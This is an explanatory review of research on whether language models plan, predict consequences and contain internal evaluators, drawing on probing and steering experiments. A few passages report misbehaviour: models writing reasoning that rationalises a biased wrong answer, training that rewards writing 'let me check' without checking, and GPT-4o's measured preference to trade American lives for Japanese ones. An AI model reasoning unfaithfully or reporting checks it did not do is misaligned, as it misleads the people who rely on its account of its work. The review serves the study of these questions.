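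A simulator of this kind has two weaknesses. First, errors build up from step to step, which Zidan and colleagues list among the main challenges for world models in general. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all 20 steps of a 20-step simulation are right only about 36% of the time. Second, text records what people chose to do, and their reasons for choosing an action can make it look as if the action caused something it didn't.

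Suppose a collection of diaries describes days on which it rained 30% of the time. The writers took an umbrella on 90% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. After the words "I took my umbrella", the right probability for rain is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.66

But taking an umbrella doesn't make it rain. Someone who decides whether to take one by tossing a coin should still expect rain with probability 0.3. A good predictor of diaries gives the first answer, while a planner needs the second. Language models can learn the difference, because text also contains explanations and reports of experiments. Reinforcement learning also encourages this, because it rewards actions that work.

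The Othello network provides more direct evidence about the effects of actions. Nanda and colleagues found that it represents which discs the latest move has just turned over. When they subtracted this information for one disc, the predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal if the disc had not changed colour. The average number of errors, measured against that altered board, fell from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore represents an effect of a move and uses it to predict which moves are legal. But the experiment only examined the effects of a move already made. It didn't test whether the network represents the effects of several moves it might make next, which it would have to do to plan.

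A language model can partly get around this by writing out a forecast for each option before it chooses, but the forecasts may not affect its choice. To find out, researchers could have an agent forecast the result of each option, replace one forecast with a worse one, and see whether the agent switches. The Othello, street-map and orbit experiments did not include this test. For the predictor half of the middle claim, they show that internal representations of a state can cause a network's output, but not that a language model chooses actions by predicting their consequences.

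### Using the same knowledge for a new task

The strong claim requires a predictor that can serve a new goal. Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested this for Othello by giving trained networks small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and should usually be able to give different answers for different positions. The networks often failed at both. They tended to treat two positions alike if the same moves were legal in each, even when the discs differed. When the researchers trained one network to output the whole board, it sometimes got discs wrong without changing which moves were legal.

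This tendency makes sense, because the original training rewarded only legal moves. It is also compatible with the accurate probes. The network contains the information about the discs, but when it learns from a few examples, it may rely on other information that is just as easy to use.

Learning to predict Othello moves did help the networks when they were trained further on a new task. The researchers trained networks to judge whether the board had more black or white discs. A network with the design that language models use reached 96% accuracy if it had first learned to predict Othello moves, and 75% if it started from random parameters. When the task was to judge whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half, the accuracies were 97% and 86%. The networks could therefore reuse some of what they had learned about the board, but only after further training. An engineer attaching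 a new evaluator to such a network couldn't assume that the predictor would work with it immediately.

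## Do language models plan ahead?

A network can represent the consequences of an action without using that representation to choose its next word. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for planning because the last word of a line limits what can sensibly come before it. If a model doesn't select a rhyme until it reaches the end of the line, there may be no rhyming word that fits what it has already written.

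### A rabbit before the line begins

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have found "rabbit" at the last moment, or it could have settled on "rabbit" first and written the line to fit. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, and Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, describe how the Anthropic team investigated this:

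1. They trained a second network to translate the model's activations into 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as a particular word.
2. They looked at the newline, the token between the two lines. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active there, before the model had written any of the second line.
3. They suppressed the "rabbit" features on that token. The model then ended the line with "habit" much more often, and the earlier words changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit".
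4. They inserted a feature for another word, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the inserted word appeared in the new line 70% of the time.
5. They made the same kind of change on other tokens, where it had no effect.

The third step is the most important because, if the model had chosen its rhyme only at the end, changing its representation of the ending would not have affected the earlier words.

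The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined, so the model may not always plan, or the features may miss some plans. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model, so other researchers have looked for planning in open models, whose parameters anyone can download.

### Preparing on purpose or by accident

Training can lead a network to prepare for later tokens. The computation at each token can use activations from earlier tokens, so training to reduce the error on a later token can also change what the network computes at earlier ones. The network might therefore compute something that doesn't help predict the next token but does help predict one several tokens later. But preparation can also be a by-product of predicting the next token. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", whatever the network computes about Texas to predict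 the next word may also help it predict "Austin".

In 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues studied whether language models plan ahead. They found little evidence of future tokens in small models' activations and a modest amount in larger ones, according to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025).

Predicting a later token from a network's activations doesn't show that the network planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many tokens ahead, but listing even numbers takes no planning. The paper requires two kinds of evidence. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write something beforehand that makes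 the word fit. A model may represent "Austin" early in the sentence about Texas, but it doesn't need that representation to write "is", so the example lacks backward planning.

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that the model hasn't written yet. They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct.

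Turning off the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had failed. Neither change had much effect on sentences that need "a", which a model can get right by defaulting to the more common article.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" features promote "an" directly, through simple association, or through intermediate steps. They froze the other features, which left the "accountant" features only their direct effect on the output. The effect on "an" became much weaker, so it normally depends on intermediate steps. This is planning by their definition, but only one word ahead.

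### Couplets in open models

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict the rhyme from the activations on the newline. The probes worked better in larger models in all three families tested, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. But in ordinary text, a probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies.

They then replaced the newline's activations with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, switched to the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. Every other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, almost never did. Those models had information about the rhyme on the newline but did not use it. They instead used the last word of the first line when they needed a rhyme, which a model can do without planning ahead.

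Jacopin's replication shows how easy it is to mistake choosing the next word for planning ahead. The first version of the paper reported a planning site like Anthropic's in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a July 2026 correction, the site was actually the final token of the prompt. In these tests, that token came just before the rhyming word, so a model could choose the word there without having planned it. Inserting "around" at that token raised the word's probability in the Gemma model from about 0.00000005 to 0.457, while changing the newline had no effect.

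Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme in all 23 open models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters, by altering the activations at a single token, the last word of the first line. They averaged the activations for lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added 1.5 times the difference to that token. Adding it to the newline token also had a pronounced effect in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

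To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took a couplet whose first line ended in "brick" and gave the model only "And stood for years, enduring every" from the second. If the model had originally chosen those words to lead up to "trick", it should often finish the line with the same rhyme without seeing "brick". All the models did this more often than chance. When the researchers had steered the model towards a new rhyme, the unfinished lines led to that rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

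Hanna and Ameisen reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Qwen-3. When they changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the largest model used the new rhyme about 40% of the time. It rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without the change. They then gave the model two unfinished second lines, one written with the change and one without, and steered it towards the new rhyme in both cases. It produced that rhyme about equally often for both, so the words written with the change hadn't made the rhyme any easier. The model usually began the line with little preparation and retrieved the sound from the first line as it approached the end.

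The two tests set different standards. Maar and colleagues' test can detect slight preparation over the last few words, such as writing "in the" before "night". Hanna and Ameisen test whether the preparation still matters while steering is already pushing the model towards the rhyme. They found features in Qwen-3 14B that prepared short phrases like "in the night", but only in a small minority of couplets. Both sets of results are compatible with models that plan a few words ahead more often than they plan a whole line.

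### How often do models plan?

Nainani and colleagues gave Anthropic's carrot line to the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no representation of "habit" that affected the line before its final word, so the model had rhymed by improvising.

They then studied 60 programming exercises that the model could solve. Their method classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Other cases were unclear, for instance because the supposedly planned token was already in the instructions or the intervention produced nonsense. In one exercise, the program had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. Features for "1" were already active when the model wrote the comma before the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket without writing a rule, and the program failed its test.

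The version of Gemma without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised exercises but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often planned too, but towards the wrong token. So instruction tuning seems to have improved planning that pretraining had already produced.

Hanna and Ameisen think that models learn to plan task by task, starting with tasks that are common and important for reducing the training error. This fits *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, which predicts that models struggle most with rare tasks. A model that learned to write "an" because it plans to write "accountant" next may have learned nothing that helps it plan a couplet. Planning learned this way is far from the general-purpose search that Wentworth expects.

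### Does the model compare its options?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had two candidate endings and used one. It may have compared them, but association could also explain the choice. The sound of "grab it" would activate words that rhyme with it, the carrot might add support for "rabbit", and the model would use the word with the most support. The interventions changed how strongly each word was represented, not how good its line would be, so they can't show that the model predicted two possible lines and preferred one.

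There is better evidence for the predictive part. With "rabbit" active, the model wrote "like a starving", so it used some knowledge of which words lead naturally to that ending. The Sokoban network does something similar when it extends a route backwards from a target. But that network also erases routes that hit a wall, and the couplet experiments haven't shown the language model similarly rejecting a rhyme because no sensible line leads to it.

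One of Nainani and colleagues' exercises called for a program that calculates a tetrahedral number, using the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The untuned model represented both the "2" in this formula and a minus sign from an incorrect formula, and it wrote the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed its representation of the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. The model may have compared the two formulas by their results and done so badly, but more likely the minus sign had stronger support.

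Jacopin also found that once the small models had committed to an answer, no later layer reversed it, even when the answer was wrong. So far, these experiments support the predictor half of the middle claim, over short distances and in some models. They don't show that anything scores the predicted results, although language models may contain evaluators elsewhere.

### Short computations and a narrow channel

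A different explanation of what language models can do is that they work like giant lookup tables of shallow circuits. On this account, the circuits share parameters, so a network can hold many more of them than it has neurons. To produce a token, the network runs circuits that match the text so far. Each circuit must output text that other circuits can use as input, and reinforcement learning strengthens the circuits that combine well. Circuits can also correct one another's errors.

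The network computes each next token in a limited number of sequential steps, because it has the same number of layers however hard the token is to choose. In the largest version of GPT-3, each layer represents a token with 12,288 numbers. Multiplying that list by a matrix means adding 12,288 products for each result, which takes 14 rounds if the additions are done in pairs. Each layer performs several such operations in sequence. The network therefore has few steps in which to try an option, follow it for a long way, and go back if it fails.

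According to the account, very little information can pass from one computation to the next. Choosing one of 50,000 tokens conveys at most log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, and the author estimates about ten in practice. The author compares this to a row of identical people working on a problem one after another. Each hears what the previous person said, thinks for about a second, then repeats it and adds one word. They would struggle to pass on a half-finished comparison of several plans.

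If this is right, most of the searching happened during training, and the finished model mainly chooses among the results. To the author, models seem to try one strategy after another and seldom use the details of a failure to build a better one. Their misbehaviour also looks opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme. Safety training could then address the harmful computations one by one. The author guesses, admittedly very speculatively, that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion such computations.

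Commenters pointed out that, besides the token itself, each layer of the network can use activations that earlier layers computed for previous tokens, and these hold far more than ten bits. The couplet experiments show this happening. In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect on the newline to five attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. These heads carry the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the newline, where later tokens can use it even though it hasn't appeared in the text. So the narrow-channel argument is wrong as it stands.

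A weaker version of the claim is still true. Within the network, information can move to later tokens only from lower layers to higher ones. What the network computes in layer 30 can affect later tokens from layer 31 upwards, but it can reach layer 5 only through a token that the model writes. A chain of internal steps therefore can't be longer than the number of layers, even if it stretches over thousands of tokens, and any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text.

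Even if each pass through a language model is shallow, a sequence of passes may add up to a long computation. MuZero's network also has a fixed depth, and MuZero plans by running it repeatedly during its search.

### Searching on paper

Suppose a model has to find two whole numbers that add up to 10 and have a product of 21. It writes 4 and 6, multiplies them to get 24, writes that this is too large, then tries 3 and 7 and gets 21. The text now contains an option, its result, a judgement of that result and a better option. If the model uses what it wrote, it has done in text what a planner does internally, and it can continue for many more steps than the network has layers.

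Reinforcement learning on tasks with verifiable answers can make a model check its work more often without rewarding the checks directly. Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times. It checks its result before answering in 20 attempts and gets 12 of them right. It doesn't check in the other 80 and gets 24 right. The success rate is 60% with a check and 30% without, compared with 36% overall. Training that rewards above-average attempts will therefore produce more checking, although the rewards depend only on the answers.

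The same process can reinforce useless habits if they often appear in successful attempts. A model may learn to write "let me check" without checking anything, so an increase in text that looks like searching doesn't prove that the model is searching more.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest another reason why reinforcement learning could encourage planning. In pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" is still given "an" from the training text before it predicts "accountant". In reinforcement learning, it has to continue from the "a" that it wrote itself. Because its early choices affect what it can write later, training could favor early choices that take later words into account.

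*Why the Architecture of LLMs Makes Them Bad at Deep Thinking* argues that written reasoning is far from sufficient for deep problems. It claims that every such problem has its own enormous space of possibilities, and that no method can explore them all with little computation. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, found its patterns and heuristics by playing many games against itself in training. An AI that solved a new problem of this kind would have to do similar work while solving it, but language models do almost all of theirs in training.

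A commenter replied that written reasoning is probably sufficient if models get enough training in using it, and that developers could build networks with internal loops if it isn't. The author accepted that almost any design would work at a large enough scale but thought that scale would be impractical. The author also called it a gut feeling that models mainly reuse existing insights.

How much searching a problem takes depends on whether the model can check partial results. Suppose a solution consists of 20 choices with two options each. If the model can check only complete solutions, it may have to try all 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. If it can check each choice as it goes, it needs at most 40 checks. Programming and mathematical proof often allow partial checks, so written search can be very effective there. It is less useful for a business strategy whose results arrive years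 later.

Scores on planning tests don't settle the dispute. Maar and colleagues cite studies from 2023 to 2025 that found explicit planning by language models to be limited, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested. High scores would also be inconclusive, since a model can score well by recalling a suitable plan.

### Does the writing drive the answer?

Written reasoning counts as planning only if it affects what the model does. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Turpin and colleagues biased models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that justified it. Later work found similar problems in newer reasoning models. In such cases, the answer seems to come first and shape the reasoning. Maar and colleagues point out that this is a kind of planning, since an answer the model hasn't written yet affects the sentences before it.

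Written reasoning can still contribute to a model's answer. If a model can solve a problem only with its notes, the notes must help, even if only by giving the network more passes in which to compute. To find out whether the content of the notes matters, researchers can edit them. In the example with the two numbers, they could replace "24, too large" with "21, correct" and see whether the model stops at 4 and 6. If it does, its choice depended on the written result. If it goes on to 3 and 7, it either detected the error or wasn't relying on that note.

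The result may well depend on the difficulty of the task. If a model can find the answer in one pass, it can write any justification afterwards. A calculation with hundreds of dependent steps can't fit into one pass, so the model has to write down intermediate steps, though it may use them differently from how a reader would.

### Memory, tools and software

Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to other software. In the usual arrangement, described in *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), the software sends the model a prompt with the user's goal, a list of available tools and the results so far. The model replies with some reasoning and a command, such as to search the web or run a program. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the next prompt and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition.

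The model predicts text, while the software determines what to store in memory, which actions to permit, when to retry and when to stop. The paper calls the boundary between them the Cartesian cut, after Descartes' division between mind and body. Everything that crosses this boundary must be text or another code that the software can interpret.

Suppose an agent is repairing a program. The model writes a change, the software runs ten tests, and seven pass. The model tries another change, only five pass, and the software restores the earlier version. The tests act as an evaluator, since their results determine which version the software keeps. But the agent didn't have to predict those results, because it could try each change safely and undo it. Trial and error can replace prediction only where mistakes do little harm.

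The middle claim requires internal states that predict and score, so the answer depends on what counts as part of the system. If the agent consists of the network, its notes and its software, then a list of options with predicted results in a memory file is an internal state. The file is available when the agent meets a new problem, unlike the people who wrote the training text, whom Garrabrant's version would count. Changing the file can also change what the agent does next.

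For safety, it makes sense to count the whole agent, including the software around the network, because the whole agent acts. It can pursue a goal over thousands of steps even if no single pass through the network looks more than a few words ahead. The software is weaker evidence about whether every highly capable AI must contain a predictive model and an evaluator, because engineers wrote the loop, the tests and the rules for retrying. Written reasoning is better evidence, because training produced the comparisons in the text without anyone programming them.

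The division also makes some parts easy to replace. An engineer can give the repair agent different tests without retraining the network, which is close to swapping the evaluator in the strong claim. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts this with the brain, where prediction is closely integrated with memory, movement and feedback processing. If that is right, human intelligence is a counterexample to the idea that every highly capable system must have cleanly separable parts.

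Tests of how well a language model plans measure a particular combination of the model and the software around it. Small changes to the wording of a prompt or the format of a memory can noticeably change what an agent does. A weak result may come from poor software around a capable model, and a minor repair to that software can make the agent much more capable.

The paper describes a possible path towards integrated agents, which learn from the consequences of their actions when to plan, act or look for more information. Such an agent might handle unfamiliar situations better because it would depend less on rules that engineers wrote in advance. It would also be harder to inspect, because decisions that engineers could read in the software or its logs would move into the network.

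## Do language models contain an evaluator?

Engineers wrote the tests that the program-repair agent uses as its evaluator. Training a language model can also involve evaluators, such as a reward model or a critic, but the finished model runs without them. GRPO doesn't use a critic, and an ordinary program can supply the reward on checkable problems, so training may not involve a learned scorer at all. If the released network scores anything by itself, it must use a mechanism that formed inside it during training.

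### What reward leaves in a network

Suppose an answer earns a reward of 1 when the group's average is 0.25. In simplified form, the training program then makes this change:

change in parameters = step size × (1 − 0.25) × gradient of ln π(answer)

The gradient is the direction that makes the answer more likely, and the 0.75 affects how far the parameters move. The network never receives that number as an input, and the formula doesn't require the updated network to calculate it.

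Alex Turner made this point about reinforcement learning in general in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If a robot gets a reward for picking up trash, training strengthens whatever computations led to the pickup, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. The robot may end up seeking trash, or just following habits that involve trash, without representing the reward. Turner therefore objects to treating a reward function as a statement of what the trained agent wants.

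Turner's argument doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning. A forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's reply that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise for reward. MuZero is a clear case, because it learns to predict rewards and searches for moves that lead to them. But nobody builds a reward predictor into a language model, so Turner's argument does apply to language models. We can't tell whether the network contains an evaluator just from knowing that it was trained with a reward.

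A language model could still develop one because it is useful. Pretraining text includes people who notice their own mistakes, and predicting when they will notice requires some sensitivity to mistakes. Reinforcement learning then rewards a model that checks weak answers and leaves good ones alone. Researchers have looked for several things that might serve as an evaluator:

- a sense of whether an answer is correct
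- an estimate of how likely the current attempt is to succeed
- a preference among outcomes
- a representation of what some described person values

A network could have all of these and still fail the middle claim, which requires a score that affects the network's own choices.

### Is this answer right?

Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. On multiple-choice and true/false questions in a suitable format, the larger models were well calibrated: about 70% of the answers they rated at 70% were right. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, but with less reliable probabilities. The models could judge an answer when asked, but this doesn't show that they do so unprompted.

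Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied models that write out long solutions. They split each solution wherever the model reached an intermediate answer and trained probes on the model's internal states to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They measured success by AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.84 for an 8-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems, and above 0.9 for a 32-billion-parameter model on harder competition problems. Probes did much worse on a similar model that had no training in long written reasoning.

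Zhang and colleagues then had a program stop the model as soon as the probe assigned a high probability to an answer being correct. This saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The models had evidently represented that the answer was right but kept generating tokens, so they weren't making full use of that information.

Probes like these can also succeed by recognising hard questions. Suppose half the questions are easy and a model gets 90% of them right, but only 30% of the rest. A probe that detects only difficulty would have an AUC of 0.81 without evaluating any answer. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested for this early in the reasoning, before the model had stated any answer. Across questions, the activations added little to predictions beyond what difficulty provided. But they still helped separate right from wrong attempts at the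 same question, which difficulty can't explain.

Models also don't seem to have special access to their own correctness. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model, each with at least 70 billion parameters, to predict the correctness of their own answers and each other's. Neither had an advantage in predicting its own. This is evidence against self-knowledge, but a model could still contain an evaluator, just as a chess program's value function still evaluates positions when another program can estimate the same values.

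### Does confidence change what the model does?

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models factual questions with four possible answers, then asked the same questions again with abstaining as a fifth option. A model's confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain in the second, even after the researchers controlled for each question's difficulty and subject matter.

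The researchers then averaged Gemma 3 27B's activations over 25 high-confidence trials and subtracted the average over 25 low-confidence trials. They added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model answered other questions. Raising the model's confidence this way made it abstain less often, and lowering it had the opposite effect.

The researchers chose trials by ranking them on the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The resulting difference may therefore include a direct signal to abstain ("choose option five"). Their statistical analysis attributes most of the effect to confidence moving between the answers and the abstention option, but a direct signal would also move confidence in this way.

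*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by taking its signal from one task and testing it on another. The three 32-billion-parameter models studied proposed an answer about eight times per problem on average, although around 87% of solutions contained only one distinct answer. Where a model proposed an answer, the researchers inserted a sentence asking for its confidence from 0 to 9. They then found the direction in the activations that separated high ratings from low ones.

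They then steered along that direction while the models solved problems without being asked about their confidence. In Qwen 3 32B, lowering the represented confidence just after a proposed answer raised the probability of a word such as "Wait" by 0.42, and increasing the confidence lowered that probability by 0.22. When they kept steering from an answer partway through a solution, raising confidence removed about four further proposals and 1,300 tokens on average across the three models, while lowering it added nearly five proposals and 2,500 tokens. Accuracy changed little.

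For comparison, Cheng and colleagues built another direction from the difference between final answers and answers that the model went on to recheck. It steered rechecking just as well but had much less effect on stated confidence, so the confidence direction seems to encode more than whether to stop. This is good evidence that a score inside the model affects a choice, though only the choice to accept an answer or keep working.

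The score isn't the only influence on whether the model stops. Without steering, the correlation between stated confidence and stopping was 0.15 overall and 0.22 within a single solution. Since most proposals aren't final, the highest possible correlations were only about 0.6, but the observed ones were still low.

A model's ability to check its own answers can also depend on very small parts of its network. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads could stop the model from verifying its attempts. They found similar components in a general reasoning model, but the disabling experiment used a task where evaluating an attempt only requires comparing a result with a target.

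### Signals of expected success

Correctness concerns an answer that already exists. A value function has to estimate what will happen later, and many learning systems improve that estimate with a temporal-difference error, which is the reward just received plus the value of the new situation, minus the value expected beforehand:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If a walker expects 6 and then reaches a square worth 9 without receiving any reward on the way, the error is +3, assuming no discount. The positive error means the situation is better than the walker expected.

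*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) looked for such errors in Llama 3 70B. The model played a text version of the two-step task without rare transitions. Each game had 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven were random. The model's parameters never changed, so anything it learned came from the record of earlier rounds in its prompt.

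Llama often found the best strategy. A simulated learner that updates stored values with temporal-difference errors matched its choices better than one driven only by immediate reward. The researchers then used a second network to translate Llama's activations into features, as the Anthropic team did with Claude. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the first learner's temporal-difference errors. Turning it off made Llama play worse and less like that learner. Turning off the feature with the weakest correlation didn't make Llama's play less like the learner's.

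A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation in the errors. The researchers also didn't compare Llama's choices with those of a planner, so the good fit doesn't show that stored values produced Llama's choices. In another experiment, Llama only had to predict the next item in a random walk, with no rewards, and its features correlated strongly with the errors that an agent would use to learn a successor representation. Some of these signals may therefore belong to a general method for learning what follows what. But in the two-step game, the feature tracked surprises about reward and affected Llama's own choices, so the result is at least suggestive evidence of an evaluator.

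Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, claim to have found a more lasting mechanism. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would solve a problem, using the model's activations before it had written anything. The probe needed fewer than 1% of the activations in a layer, which the team calls "value neurons". The table shows the share of a set of mathematics problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved after the team set 1% of the activations in one layer to zero. Before the change, the model solved 75.2%.

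| Numbers set to zero | Average solved, layers 2 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
| Random selection | 74.6% |
| Important for predicting the next token | 76.4% |
| Selected by Wanda, a method for removing unneeded parts of networks | 65.8% |

Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero also lowered scores on two other reasoning tests, but barely affected scores on two tests of factual recall. This shows that the neurons matter for reasoning, but the model may need them for something other than estimating success. The team calls its causal evidence preliminary and warns that value neurons may overlap with unusually large activations, which could make removing them disruptive. The predictions were only modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems, against 0.62 for a guess based on the question's length.

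Xu and colleagues also found neurons that track whether a paragraph of reasoning has improved the chance of success. A program that used these neurons to choose among four candidate paragraphs raised average accuracy to 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. Because the program made the choice, the experiment doesn't show that the model itself uses these neurons to choose its next step.

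### Preferences among outcomes

An agent can estimate its chances of success accurately without caring what it succeeds at. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models consistently prefer some states of the world to others. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ, so that

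P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If one outcome's average is 1 higher than the other's and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose it about 92% of the time.

Utility functions fit the models' choices better as the models got larger. Circular preferences fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, while random choices would produce them in 25%. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Simple probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

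These results strongly support the weak claim's ranking, at least for answers to such questions. But the researchers averaged the answers over different wordings and both orders of the options, and a stable average can hide choices that depend heavily on how someone asks. Suppose a model chooses x 95% of the time when x comes first and 45% of the time when it comes second. The average is 70%, a moderate preference for x, although the order changes which option the model usually picks. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' stances on moral dilemmas shifted substantially when the question was worded negatively.

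In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether the rankings affect anything else. They first measured seven models' preferences and could predict new choices with 94.4% average accuracy. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the models in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the promised outcome.

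Texts written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of comparisons with texts written for a low-ranked one, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have written better texts, because adding an appeal for greater effort produced a text that won 76.8% of comparisons. They did respond to some consequences. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the text won only 40.5% of comparisons with one written for no stated outcome. Training against harmful requests could explain this result even if the models have no general ranking of outcomes.

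In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues provide the best evidence of a preference that affects choices. They had models choose between two tasks at a time and trained a simple probe to predict the utilities inferred from those choices. On Gemma-3-27B, the correlation between predicted and measured utilities was 0.87 for new tasks. They then steered the model toward one task by adding the probe's direction to that task's activations and subtracting it from the other's. Varying the sign and strength of the steering moved the probability of choosing that task from about 0.01 to 0.99. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

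The probe could have been detecting a task's subject instead of how much the model favoured the task. To test this, the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character. The score for harmful tasks, relative to harmless ones, rose from −4.52 to +1.15. A probe trained on a separate network that encodes only the text still scored the harmless tasks higher. Telling a model that it adores cheese also raised the score of tasks about cheese. The direction therefore seems to track what the model currently favours, and it affects what the model chooses.

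But the same steering methods failed on Qwen-3.5-122B, although the probe predicted that model's preferences even better. The researchers suggest that Qwen's different design may be the reason. Gemma's result still shows that a language model can contain an evaluator in the sense the middle claim requires, but it doesn't show that every capable model has one in this form.

It is less clear whether such an evaluator can be replaced. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model towards the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in new situations. But retraining can change the whole network, so this result doesn't show that the preferences occupy a separable part of it. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on Qwen's usual assistant character gave almost no information about a version retrained to be sadistic, and vice versa.

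### Whose preferences?

A model that predicts what Anna would pay for a painting represents something about her values. That representation is part of a predictive model, just as a representation of her address would be. It becomes part of an evaluator when the model uses it to decide how much to bid on Anna's behalf.

Such estimates may be a poor basis for decisions. If Anna would pay $12 for a mug and $5 for a pen, she should be willing to pay $7 to swap the pen for the mug. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to make judgements like these about people described to them, and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the answers. An agent could therefore rely on different values for Anna depending on which question its software sent to the model.

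The boundary between representing a person's values and having them is also less clear in a language model than in a human. When Gemma played the evil character, it chose tasks according to that character's preferences. These had a correlation of −0.15 with the usual assistant's preferences, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of +0.24. Gilg and colleagues steered six characters along the same direction, and the average probability of choosing the favoured task went from about 0.05 to 0.95. The characters apparently share some machinery for ranking tasks, while the prompt changes which tasks rank highly. The middle claim can hold for each character, but a safety researcher who has measured the assistant's preferences can't assume that they will still apply after the prompt changes.

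### How does this compare with the evidence for a predictor?

The Othello experiments were more exact, because the rules of the game determined how the network's predictions should change after each intervention. Experiments on evaluators usually raise or lower a single quantity and check whether some behaviour rises or falls with it. A simple signal for "stop" or "do this task" could produce a similar result. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) points out that several interventions can have the same effect on behaviour, so a successful one need not match a representation that the model naturally uses.

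But the Othello networks were small and trained only on that game. Gilg's and Cheng's teams intervened on large, general language models and changed choices that those models ordinarily make. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), researchers intervened on predictions by changing language models' internal beliefs about how an opponent would play in simple repeated games. The models' own strategies moved in the expected direction in around 70% of trials, and the paper calls the beliefs' influence on action weak. So for large language models, the evidence that internal scores affect choices is at least as strong as the evidence that internal predictions do.

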